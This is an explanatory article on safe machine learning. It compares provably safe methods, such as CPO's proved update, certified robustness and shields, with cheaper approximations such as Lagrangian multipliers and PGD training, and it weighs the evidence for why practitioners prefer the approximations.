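# Why practitioners replace safe learning methods that carry strong guarantees with cheaper approximations

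## What a safety guarantee for a learned system states

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data or trial and error, not from rules written by a programmer. When such a system steers a vehicle, doses a drug or recognizes an obstacle, its builders want to know in advance that it will stay within certain limits. Testing gives them part of that assurance, and researchers have also developed methods that come with proofs. Some are training procedures with a theorem about how often the resulting system will break a limit. Others are checking procedures that prove a network cannot make a particular mistake. Most people, however, usually run less demanding approximations of these methods, about which the designers can prove less, or nothing.

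A guarantee is a proved statement about a learned system that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for one particular input or system. For either one, someone must first express the safety requirement mathematically. The requirement is usually a limit on expected cost for agents, and a limit on how far small changes to the input can alter the answer for classifying networks.

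### A limit on expected cost

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, so that total reward rises. A designer can discourage danger by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but nobody can read the right penalty off the safety requirement beforehand. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. For this reason Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2019 that the field adopt the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as its standard. This framework, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, keeps cost apart from reward:

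maximize E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r is the reward and c the cost at each step of an episode, E is the average over many episodes, and d is a limit that a human picks.

The simplest robot in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym benchmark must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, which are circles marked on the floor. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to a total whose average per episode may not exceed d, which is 25. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the robot may be in danger for 2.5% of the time on average. A policy satisfies this constraint if it is in a hazard for 25 steps of every episode, or if it avoids hazards in nineteen of every twenty episodes and stays in one for 500 steps of the other.

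### Robustness around an input

Image classifiers have a different weakness. Someone who adds carefully chosen noise to a photograph of a panda, too faint for a person to notice, can make a network label it a gibbon. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define the property that rules this out. A classifier F is robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if

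F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The threat model is the set of permitted changes to an input. A common threat model for images allows each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its full range. Testing every permitted image is infeasible, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can take 17 settings, the number of variants has about 3,780 digits.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property of this kind and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard vocabulary. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Sound and complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method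 can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Sound but incomplete verifiers save time by enclosing all of a layer's possible outputs in a simpler set. The enclosure that takes the least computation is interval bounds, which give each neuron a lower and an upper value. If the whole enclosure lies on the right side of the decision boundary, the property holds. If the enclosure crosses the boundary, the verifier cannot determine whether the property holds.

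Attack programs err in the opposite direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches step by step for a harmful change within the threat model. When it finds one, the network is certainly not robust at that image. When it finds none, a better search might still succeed. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, PGD breaks 30 of those, and a sound verifier proves 45 robust. The true number lies somewhere from 45, the certified accuracy, to 60, the empirical robust accuracy. (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use "complete" more loosely, for any method that accepts every true property. On that usage an attack search is complete, though not sound.)

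A verifier whose method is sound on paper can also have bugs in its code. Most test problems for verifiers have no known answer when every attack fails, so a false "holds" can go unnoticed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a set of problems with planted violations that PGD has trouble finding. A verifier that reports a proof on one of these violated properties probably has a bug.

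A safety proof can be correct for an idealized network and still not hold for the deployed one. Verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round, so their outputs depend on the order and precision of the operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed versions.

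### Where guarantees differ

The timing of a safety guarantee matters most to people who train on real equipment, because a simulated robot can crash without damage. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) recorded whether a theorem covers each algorithm's safety during training, after convergence, or neither. Of the 18 algorithms they list that learn by acting under an expected-cost limit, 12 have neither guarantee. These 12 include Constrained Policy Optimization, which tries to keep every update within the limit, and the methods that combine cost with the reward using a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost.

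Even theorems that cover the learning process can allow unsafe episodes. Many of them concern primal-dual algorithms, which update the policy and the multiplier together, and bound the total violation across episodes. Overcautious episodes count as negative violations in that total, so they can cancel out unsafe ones. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm could have zero total violation while using an unsafe policy every other episode. The proofs guarantee safety only for a mixture, a policy drawn at random from all those that training produced. Müller and colleagues therefore add up only the positive violations, and they proved that an efficient primal-dual algorithm can make the average of these shrink towards zero. Their proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, which excludes most robots. Theorists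 are still working on guarantees for the last policy instead of the mixture, as in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026).

An expected-cost limit also differs from a limit at every step. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the example of torque in a robot arm, where exceeding the maximum once can ruin the hardware even if the average is good. A limit on the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode falls between the two. The chance of at least one unsafe step is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on expected cost also bounds this probability. For the Safety Gym robot, however, the bound is 25, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1. To guarantee a 5% limit this way, the designer would have to lower d from 25 to 0.05, which would rule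 out some acceptable policies, such as one that enters a hazard in 1% of episodes and stays there for 100 steps. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter formulations usually reduce reward too.

Some guarantees hold with certainty and others only with high probability. Randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by majority vote over many noisy copies, gives the second kind. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) estimates the vote from a sample, so an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives the usual settings as 100,000 copies per image and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, which allows for about ten false certificates over 10,000 images. In reinforcement learning, the chance of failure can grow during training. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards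 Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound on constraint violation that may fail with some small probability at each policy update, and these probabilities add up over the run.

The last difference is which inputs a proof covers. Most robustness certificates cover only the inputs close to one given image, because useful properties of a complex network as a whole are hard to find, according to *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021). A certified accuracy of 60% is therefore proven for particular test images but is only a statistical estimate for the next photograph a camera takes. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) addresses this with a classifier that abstains whenever it cannot certify its own answer. Every answer it gives comes with a proof, but users get no answer for some inputs.

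### Three kinds of approximation

Practical methods differ greatly in how much of the theory they preserve. Some still prove a true but weaker statement. Suppose the correct class beats its rivals by a margin of at least 2 everywhere in the permitted region, but interval bounds show only that the margin is at least −1. The bound is correct but too loose to certify this robust image, though it never leads to a certificate for a fragile one. The theorem of Mestres and colleagues is also weaker in this way. Earlier versions assumed unbiased estimates of cost, which proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, does not supply. The new version accepts biased estimates, but it only limits the violation to a margin that grows with the bias, rather than ruling it out.

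Other approximations move the proof to another stage or make it probabilistic. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes SABR, a method that computes bounds during training for only a small box inside the permitted region. The training loss no longer bounds the worst case, so any certificate comes from a complete verifier that checks the network after training. Randomized smoothing also moves the proof to the time of checking, and the proof holds only with some probability of error.

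A third kind provides only measurements as evidence of safety. Training against PGD attacks produces networks that resist the attacks people have tried, with no certificate for any image. A method that has a theorem can also belong to this kind if its users run it outside the theorem's assumptions. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk, crawl and squat with fewer violations than plain PPO, but they state that the runs broke the theorem's conditions on step size and the number of trial episodes, so the evidence that this robot is safe consists of training curves and hardware trials.

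### What a guarantee costs

The most visible drawback of a strong guarantee is the compute needed for training. In the theorem of Mestres and colleagues, the number of episodes needed before each update grows slightly faster than the number of weights in the policy. With 100,000 weights, gradient estimates bounded by 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of one in 100,000, their formula gives nearly 500 million episodes per update. Tighter bounds on the gradients would greatly reduce that number, but it would still grow with network size.

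Checking the guarantee and running the system require compute after training, sometimes at every decision. Mangal and colleagues report that researchers typically evaluate smoothing methods on 1% of the ImageNet validation images because certifying the full set would take too long.

Engineering labour is harder to count, and the simpler method does not always need less of it. In the squatting task, plain PPO with a hand-set safety penalty matched the constrained algorithm of Mestres and colleagues once they had found the right penalty weight, but that weight varied from task to task and they knew no way to choose it in advance. Certified training also requires tuning, and one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues discuss needed up to 250 evaluations to tune a method.

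Safety guarantees can also reduce performance. Kaulen and colleagues note that networks trained for certification generally do far worse on unaltered images than conventional ones. In Safety Gym, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier kept constraint costs close to the limit and earned 24% of the reward of unconstrained PPO, averaged over 18 environments. The multiplier method carries no guarantee in this setting, so the 76% loss in reward came from avoiding hazards with that algorithm rather than from obtaining a proof.

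### Rival explanations

The most familiar explanation for the move to approximations is that guarantees take too much computing and too much work. If so, practitioners would be expected to return to guaranteed methods as hardware and algorithms improve, and to use them already where networks are small. A second explanation is that guaranteed methods perform poorly. Practitioners would then reject them even if they took no extra computing or work, because the resulting system does its job badly or because the approximation turns out safer when someone measures both.

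Guarantees may also not cover what users need to know. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more security than they get. Mangal and colleagues defend certification but present the objections fairly. Real attackers need not limit themselves to tiny pixel changes and often cannot control every pixel, and a classifier is usually one part of a larger system whose safety also depends on other parts. They also observe that certified defences were never widely used, so practitioners in this field had little to abandon. If this is because the certificates don't meet users' needs, even accurate ones that are quick to compute would go unused.

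Research habits are the remaining possible explanation. Researchers who tune their own method by hand and report one favourable configuration can make a technique look better or worse than it is. When Kaulen and colleagues systematically searched the settings of several certified training methods, most of the methods beat their published results, and the apparent progress of recent years shrank. Software also shapes research habits. Wachi and colleagues advise newcomers that it is easiest to take an algorithm from a well-used library, and those libraries mostly implement two of the seven constraint formulations in their survey.

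## Constrained reinforcement learning: from a proved update to an adjustable penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning is a good test of these explanations because one researcher worked on both a method with a proved guarantee and a simpler alternative. In 2017 Joshua Achiam and three colleagues at Berkeley proved that a particular way of updating a policy never exceeds a cost limit. They judged the proved update too slow to use, so they built an approximation of it, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Two years later Achiam helped run a benchmark in which an older, simpler method kept costs far closer to the limit than CPO did, although the older method has no theoretical guarantee for the policies an agent uses while it is still learning. He then worked on improving the simpler method.

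### The update that the proof covers

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) measures cost as a discounted total. The cost of an unsafe step t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number just below 1. If no step costs more than 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The limit d applies to the expected value of this total.

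To keep every policy within the limit, an algorithm has to predict the cost of a new policy before the agent has used it, from data that the current policy produced. The prediction rests on the cost advantage A_C(s, a), the amount by which taking action a in situation s raises expected future cost compared with following the current policy. An exact formula for the change in cost exists, but it averages these advantages over the situations that the new policy will visit, and the agent has no record of those yet. Achiam and colleagues averaged over the situations that the current policy visits and put a bound on the resulting error:

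J_C(new) ≤ J_C(old) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) + √2 · γ · ε · √KL / (1 − γ)²

J_C is a policy's expected discounted cost. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here averaged over situations. ε is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected cost advantage in any situation.

The proved update considers only policies for which the whole right-hand side is at most d. It picks the one whose predicted reward, after a similar deduction for error, is highest. If the first policy meets the limit, every later policy does too, and expected reward never falls. The update always has at least one permitted choice, which is to leave the policy unchanged. The proof assumes the averages are known exactly, but a real agent estimates them from a batch of episodes.

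The last term makes the update slow. With γ at 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the error by 10,000. Suppose ε is 1, the current policy's cost is 1 below the limit, and the middle term is zero. The KL between the new and old policies can then be at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹, whereas Achiam and colleagues allowed 0.01 in their experiments. KL grows with the square of the change in the network's weights, so the proved update would move the weights about 1/1,400 as far as the update in those experiments.

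That figure is too pessimistic, because ε also shrinks as the two policies get closer. If ε is 1 at a KL of 0.01 and falls in proportion to the length of the policy step, the permitted KL rises to about 7 × 10⁻⁶ and the step is 37 times shorter instead of 1,400. One simulated robot in the 2017 experiments learned to run after around 350 updates of 100,000 simulated steps each. If each update were 37 times shorter, covering the same path would take about 13,000 updates, or 1.3 billion simulated steps instead of 35 million. Achiam and colleagues argued from the formula alone that the policy steps would be too small, and did not test the proved update in their experiments.

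### A trust region in place of the error term

Reinforcement learning researchers had already met this problem when they tried to guarantee that reward would improve. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), published in 2015, drops the theoretical penalty on the difference between two policies and puts a fixed cap on that difference instead. CPO does the same for cost:

maximize E[A] subject to J_C(old) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and KL ≤ δ

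Here A is the reward advantage and δ is the size of the trust region, the limit on how far one update may move the policy. The error term no longer appears in the cost constraint, so a policy can satisfy this version and still exceed the real limit. Proposition 2 of the 2017 paper bounds the excess:

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the square root is about 0.141. Multiplying it by 0.99 and dividing by 0.0001 gives a permitted excess of about 1,400. The discounted cost cannot exceed 100 even if every step the robot takes is unsafe, so the bound rules out nothing. Reducing the excess to 1 with ε still at 1 would take a δ near 5 × 10⁻⁹.

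The bound is even looser with the settings that Achiam and colleagues used. They kept δ at 0.01 but set γ to 0.995, which gives a permitted excess of about 5,600 when ε is 1, against a maximum possible cost of 200. An ε of 1 is not an extreme assumption, since it means that in some situation the new policy's choice of action adds or removes about one future unsafe step. With a limit of 10, which they used in two of their tasks, the bound excludes nothing unless ε is below about 0.034.

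### From the trust region to working code

Even the trust-region problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO solves a simplified copy. It treats reward and cost as straight-line functions of the weights near the current policy, and the KL as a quadratic one. If x is the change in the weights, the problem becomes

maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, c is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit (negative if it is safe), and H is a matrix that describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes as the weights move. With a single cost constraint, a formula gives the answer directly:

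x = H⁻¹(g − νb) / λ

The number ν is a Lagrange multiplier, so CPO also uses an adjustable penalty. It calculates a new value for ν at every update, however, from the current gradients and excess.

The matrix H has one row and one column for each weight. The policy for the four-legged "ant" robot had roughly 4,500 weights, so H has about 20 million entries. Inverting it at every update is impractical, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient method, which repeatedly multiplies vectors by H.

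A line search then corrects some of the errors these simplifications introduce. The program tests the proposed policy against the trust-region constraints, using estimates from the sampled episodes, and shortens the step until the policy passes. Proposition 2 covers any policy that truly satisfies those constraints, however the program found it. The remaining gap between the code and the proposition is sampling error, because the program only has estimates of the advantages and the current cost.

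Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back. CPO then ignores reward and moves in the direction that lowers cost fastest. The proved update would never need this recovery step, since none of its policies would be over the limit.

Achiam and colleagues also used two measures that the theory does not cover. First, they trained a second network to predict the chance that the robot would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, 20 for most tasks, and added this prediction to the cost, so that the constraint begins to bind before the robot reaches the danger. They intended this "cost shaping" as a margin of safety against the approximations. Second, they had to search for a good setting in the formula that estimates cost advantages, because with a poor one, the larger robots' cost gradients were much too large and the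 algorithm took unsafe steps.

### The multiplier method

The main alternative is decades older as mathematics and much simpler to program. The Lagrangian method subtracts cost from reward with a weight λ and lets the agent maximize the difference:

L = J − λ(J_C − d)

After each policy update, the algorithm also adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

The learning rate α sets how quickly the weight responds. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) illustrates the adjustable penalty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer sets only the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

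Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can use this method, because it only changes the quantity that the agent maximizes. The drawback is that λ depends on past violations. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, the learning rate is 0.01 and a robot averages 75 unsafe steps, each update raises λ by 0.5. If the right weight is 3, λ reaches it from zero after six updates. But the robot takes time to change its behaviour, and if it still averages 75 unsafe steps for another four updates, λ reaches 5 and the robot becomes overcautious. If its average then drops to 15, λ falls by only 0.1 per update and takes twenty updates to return to 3. As λ falls, the robot takes more risks, and the cycle can repeat.

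Achiam and colleagues note that the multiplier method is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only at convergence, when the policy and multiplier have both stopped changing. Proofs that it converges have also required the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so an agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots. In the Circle task, the robot earned reward for running around a wide circle but had to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In the Gather task, it collected apples and avoided bombs. They tested a simple point-shaped robot and the ant on both tasks, and a humanoid only on Circle. The multiplier method used the same trust region and line search as CPO, so the two algorithms differed mainly in how they chose the weight on cost.

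CPO kept cost close to the limit in all five combinations. The multiplier method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In Ant-Circle it looked safe until the ant learned to run, at around update 350, and then cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations for the point robot but greatly reduced its reward. Fixed penalties did worse. In Ant-Circle, a weight of 1 produced an ant that ignored the limit, and a weight of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward.

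For four of the five combinations, the researchers plotted the shaped cost, which includes the failure predictor's warning. The shaped cost is never lower than the true cost, so the plots did not hide violations, but CPO was running with a safety margin in those cases. A separate comparison on the true cost indicated that the margin made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation error, and that CPO came close to the limit even without it.

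### Safety Gym reverses the result

Ray and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019 on 18 harder environments, with three random seeds for each. Every episode had a new layout, so a robot could not memorize a safe route. They tested TRPO and PPO without constraints, both algorithms with a multiplier, and CPO. The multiplier methods and CPO had the same cost limit of 25. PPO replaces TRPO's second-order calculation with ordinary gradient steps and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction.

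The table gives their averages over all 18 environments, with unconstrained PPO scaled to 1. Violation is the excess over the limit at the end of training. Cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
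| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

If unconstrained PPO averaged 125 unsafe steps per episode in some environment, CPO's violation score of 0.593 would correspond to about 84 unsafe steps, and TRPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.018 to about 27. Runs that end below the limit count as zero, so random variation around the limit alone can produce a small positive average like 0.018.

The cost rates are more surprising than the final violations, because CPO's main appeal was safety during training. Over the full run, the multiplier methods had only about 40% of CPO's cost rate. They still went through unsafe periods, but CPO stayed above the limit in almost every environment.

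Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation error and inferred that their environments were harder than those used in 2017. They did not isolate the cause, and other explanations are possible. They tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warned that each might be able to do better. They left out the failure predictor, which had compensated for most of CPO's error in the 2017 experiments. This probably hurt CPO, but CPO had been nearly safe without the predictor in 2017, which suggests that harder tasks mattered too. They also did not try CPO with a limit below 25, as a user who knew that it exceeded its limit might well do.

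The multiplier methods kept violations low but lost much of the reward, and their averages combine very different results for the three robots. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned a normalized return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054, so they met the limit but barely did the task. CPO earned 0.552 on that robot, but its violation score of 1.065 was worse than that of PPO with no constraint at all. The point robot gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't need to walk. There TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 with a violation of 0.014, and CPO earned 1.005 with a violation of 0.353, so the multiplier method was safer even when its robot did useful work.

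Someone might choose TRPO-Lagrangian over CPO for its better measured safety, but not to save computation, because both use a trust region and second-order calculations. PPO-Lagrangian did slightly worse than TRPO-Lagrangian on both return and violation in this benchmark, so the reason to choose it is that its updates are simpler and take less computation.

Others have tried to keep CPO's reasoning without its computationally demanding calculations. FOCOPS (2020) works out the best constrained update as if the policy could take any form, then trains the network towards it with ordinary gradients. CUP (2022) first updates the policy to increase reward, then moves it back towards the constraint, also without second-order calculations.

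### Why CPO's author changed direction

In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) describes these projects in the order they happened. He writes that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and inspired his group to "press in a different direction". He next wanted a method that worked across many tasks, as the multiplier methods had, and reacted as quickly as CPO without its approximation errors. He also criticizes CPO and its relatives for their complexity, including the time the line search takes. But the benchmark result comes first in his account, which doesn't suggest that he would have left CPO for simpler code alone.

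He also wrote that differences between deep learning methods often come from undeclared differences in tuning, which is a reason for caution about all such comparisons. In the same thesis, he reviewed a separate line of research and suspected that tuning explained most of its apparent progress. The same doubt applies to his own experiments of 2017 and 2019, which gave opposite answers.

His new method came from control engineering. Adam Stooke, Achiam and Pieter Abbeel published it in 2020, and it forms a chapter of the thesis. They observed that the standard multiplier update is what engineers call integral control, because λ is a running sum of past violations. A system under badly tuned integral control swings back and forth around its target, with the correction always arriving late. Engineers usually add two terms, and the result is a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller:

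λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · ΣΔ + K_D · rise)

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, ΣΔ is its running sum, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero, and "rise" is the latest increase in cost, counted as zero if cost fell. The three K values, called gains, set the strength of each term. The proportional term takes effect as soon as cost exceeds the limit and disappears as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term can raise the penalty while cost is rising but still below the limit. The formula is the ordinary multiplier update when K_P and K_D are zero.

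In the robot example above, where the cost stayed at 75 for ten updates, a K_P of 0.04 would add 2 to the penalty from the first update. The total penalty would reach 3 after two or three updates instead of six, and the added 2 would disappear once the cost returned to 25.

Experiments on Safety Gym supported the idea. With only the integral term, a small K_I gave large, slow swings in cost. A large K_I removed the swings, but λ jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term damped the swings at small K_I and kept reward high. It also lowered total constraint violations during training in all four environments the researchers examined, for most values of K_I. The derivative term prevented cost from overshooting the limit when it first approached it.

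Achiam describes these results as a new state of the art on the benchmark, but the conditions differed from those of 2019. The policy network was larger and had memory. The four-legged robot, which had earned almost no reward under a limit of 25, now had limits between 50 and 200. The researchers also chose the gains by hand, to show that doing so was easy.

The right multiplier also depends on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the correct λ becomes ten times larger and the old gains adjust it too weakly. The 2020 work corrects for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient. On the simplest robot, learning then looked nearly the same with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

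None of this came with a new theorem about safety during training. According to the thesis, the ordinary multiplier method's swings make it unsuitable when the limit represents a catastrophe that must not happen even once. The evidence that PID control reduces these swings is experimental.

### Multipliers still oscillate in 2026

Multiplier methods can exceed their cost limit for much of training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, combined four learning algorithms with the ordinary multiplier and with the PID version, and tested each combination on two driving tasks. Cost exceeded the limit during 55% to 81% of training with the ordinary multiplier and 45% to 73% with PID. PID had the lower rate in seven of the eight comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs.

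Their own controller is more elaborate. It keeps a running estimate of how factors other than the multiplier, such as noise and changes in the policy, affect the cost, and corrects for them. It also starts with a target near the robot's current cost and gradually lowers it to the real limit, deliberately tolerating some violations early on. The range fell to 29–71%, and the new controller had the lowest rate in all eight comparisons.

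Zhang and colleagues present the controller as less sensitive to its settings, and every setting they tried beat the ordinary multiplier and PID on the test task, with one exception in a different measure of cost. The absolute results still varied widely. With PPO on one driving task, increasing a single gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%. The TRPO baseline with an ordinary multiplier also varied, with a violation rate on that task of 64% in one table and 87% in another, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. They also proved results about stability and delay, but only for a simplified equation for how cost responds to the multiplier, with a bound on outside disturbances. These proofs don't establish that a real training run follows that equation.

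Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) are more critical of PID in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. They say it adds settings to tune, lacks theoretical guarantees and often does no better than the ordinary update. They study limits that apply in every situation, which require a different multiplier for each situation. A neural network has to supply these multipliers, which makes the swings worse. When the network raises the penalty in a dangerous situation, it tends to raise it in similar but safe situations too, and later training can erase a penalty that the agent still needs.

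Their remedy adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, while the multipliers take longer to adjust. This is similar to the 2020 method, since Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel had shown that a squared penalty with a single multiplier amounts to proportional plus integral control. The new method does have a convergence theorem. Under standard assumptions, the multipliers settle, and any policy the process converges to is both safe and optimal. Like the older theory, the theorem describes the end result of training but does not bound how many violations occur before then.

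### What was lost on paper and what was lost in practice

The largest loss of formal guarantees came before anyone chose multipliers over CPO. The proved update keeps every policy within the limit, but the trust-region version replaced that guarantee with a bound so loose that, at the published settings, no policy could violate it. A practitioner who switched from CPO to a multiplier in 2019 therefore gave up a theorem that had provided the robot no protection.

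CPO's bound can still be informative in other tasks. In a task with a short horizon, where γ is 0.9, if a designer set δ to 0.0001 and could show that ε stays below 0.1, the bound would permit an excess of about 0.13 out of a possible 10. Smaller steps tighten the bound but lengthen training by an amount the designer can estimate. The multiplier method has no setting that tightens a bound in this way, so someone who trains on real equipment and can accept slow progress loses something by choosing it. Even with CPO, though, sampling error could still cause the real excess to be larger than the bound permits.

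The practical loss is harder to establish, because the experiments compared CPO with the multiplier methods but neither with the proved update. In 2017 the multiplier method reacted too slowly when the ant learned to run, but CPO did not. By 2019 the results had reversed, and CPO was less safe than the multiplier methods. Those methods lost reward instead, including nearly all of it on the hardest robot.

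Neither approach kept its agents within the limit throughout training on the harder benchmarks. At the violation rates measured in the 2026 driving tasks, a physical robot would spend between 29% and 81% of the learning period over the limit, depending on the algorithm and the controller. Designers who need protection at every step therefore add a separate mechanism that can block an action before the robot carries it out.

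## Shields and barrier functions: safety at every step

A mechanism that blocks unsafe actions has to look well ahead, because an accident can become unavoidable long before it happens. A car that drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 50 metres from the obstacle, the car is still safe. If it holds its speed for one more second, it will be 30 metres away and will hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second even under full braking. The mechanism must therefore prevent the car from holding its speed for that second.

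Control engineers call a set of states controlled invariant if every state in it has an action available that keeps the system inside the set. For the car, this set contains every combination of distance and speed that leaves enough room to stop. If the system starts in the set and a filter allows only actions that keep it there, no violation happens during training or afterwards, whatever policy proposes the actions. Shields and control barrier functions are two ways to find such a set and check actions against it.

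### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the safe set automatically. One example is a 100-litre hot water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and the outflow is 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designer writes these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always hold. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a model with finitely many states that allows everything the real tank can do and needs no probabilities.

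A program turns the rules and the abstraction into a game between the agent, which sets the valve, and the environment, which chooses the flows. It starts with all states that break no rule and deletes those from which the environment can force a violation on the next move. It then deletes the states from which the environment can force the game into a deleted state. It repeats this step until there are no more states to delete, and the remaining states form the safe set.

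The tank's game has 602 states. The finished shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate would add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94 litres.

The proof holds for any learning algorithm, because the shield uses only the proposed action and the state. But the proof assumes that the abstraction includes everything the environment can do. If the pipe could deliver 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow from 93 litres and the proof would not apply.

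In some environments no action is entirely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines an action's risk as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold. The threshold applies to each decision separately, so risk can build up. An agent that takes an avoidable 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one violation.

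### How the number of states grows

A shield for the braking car could divide distance and speed into 100 values each, which gives 10,000 states. A more realistic model might add the car's position in the lane, its heading, its steering angle and the speed of the car in front. With 100 values each, these six dimensions give 100⁶ = 10¹² states. Storing one byte per state would take a terabyte, and a computer that checked a million states per second would need more than eleven days to check them all once. For a humanoid robot with 29 joints, dividing each joint angle and joint speed into 100 values would give 10¹¹⁶ states.

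Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the standard way to compute the largest safe set of a continuously moving system, normally uses such a grid. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) both put its practical limit at five dimensions.

A good abstraction can postpone the problem, because a shield needs to track only the features that matter for safety. Alshiekh and colleagues trained an agent to play an Atari submarine game from screen images, but its shield tracked only depth, oxygen and the number of rescued divers.

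### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes the safe set with a formula instead of a table. The designer chooses a function h of the state x that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems that move according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state and u is the control input, such as acceleration. The function h qualifies if, in every state, some available u satisfies

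ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality allows h to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. Any sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the safe set, provided the slope of h is not zero at the edge. If noise pushes the system out, the same controller steers it back.

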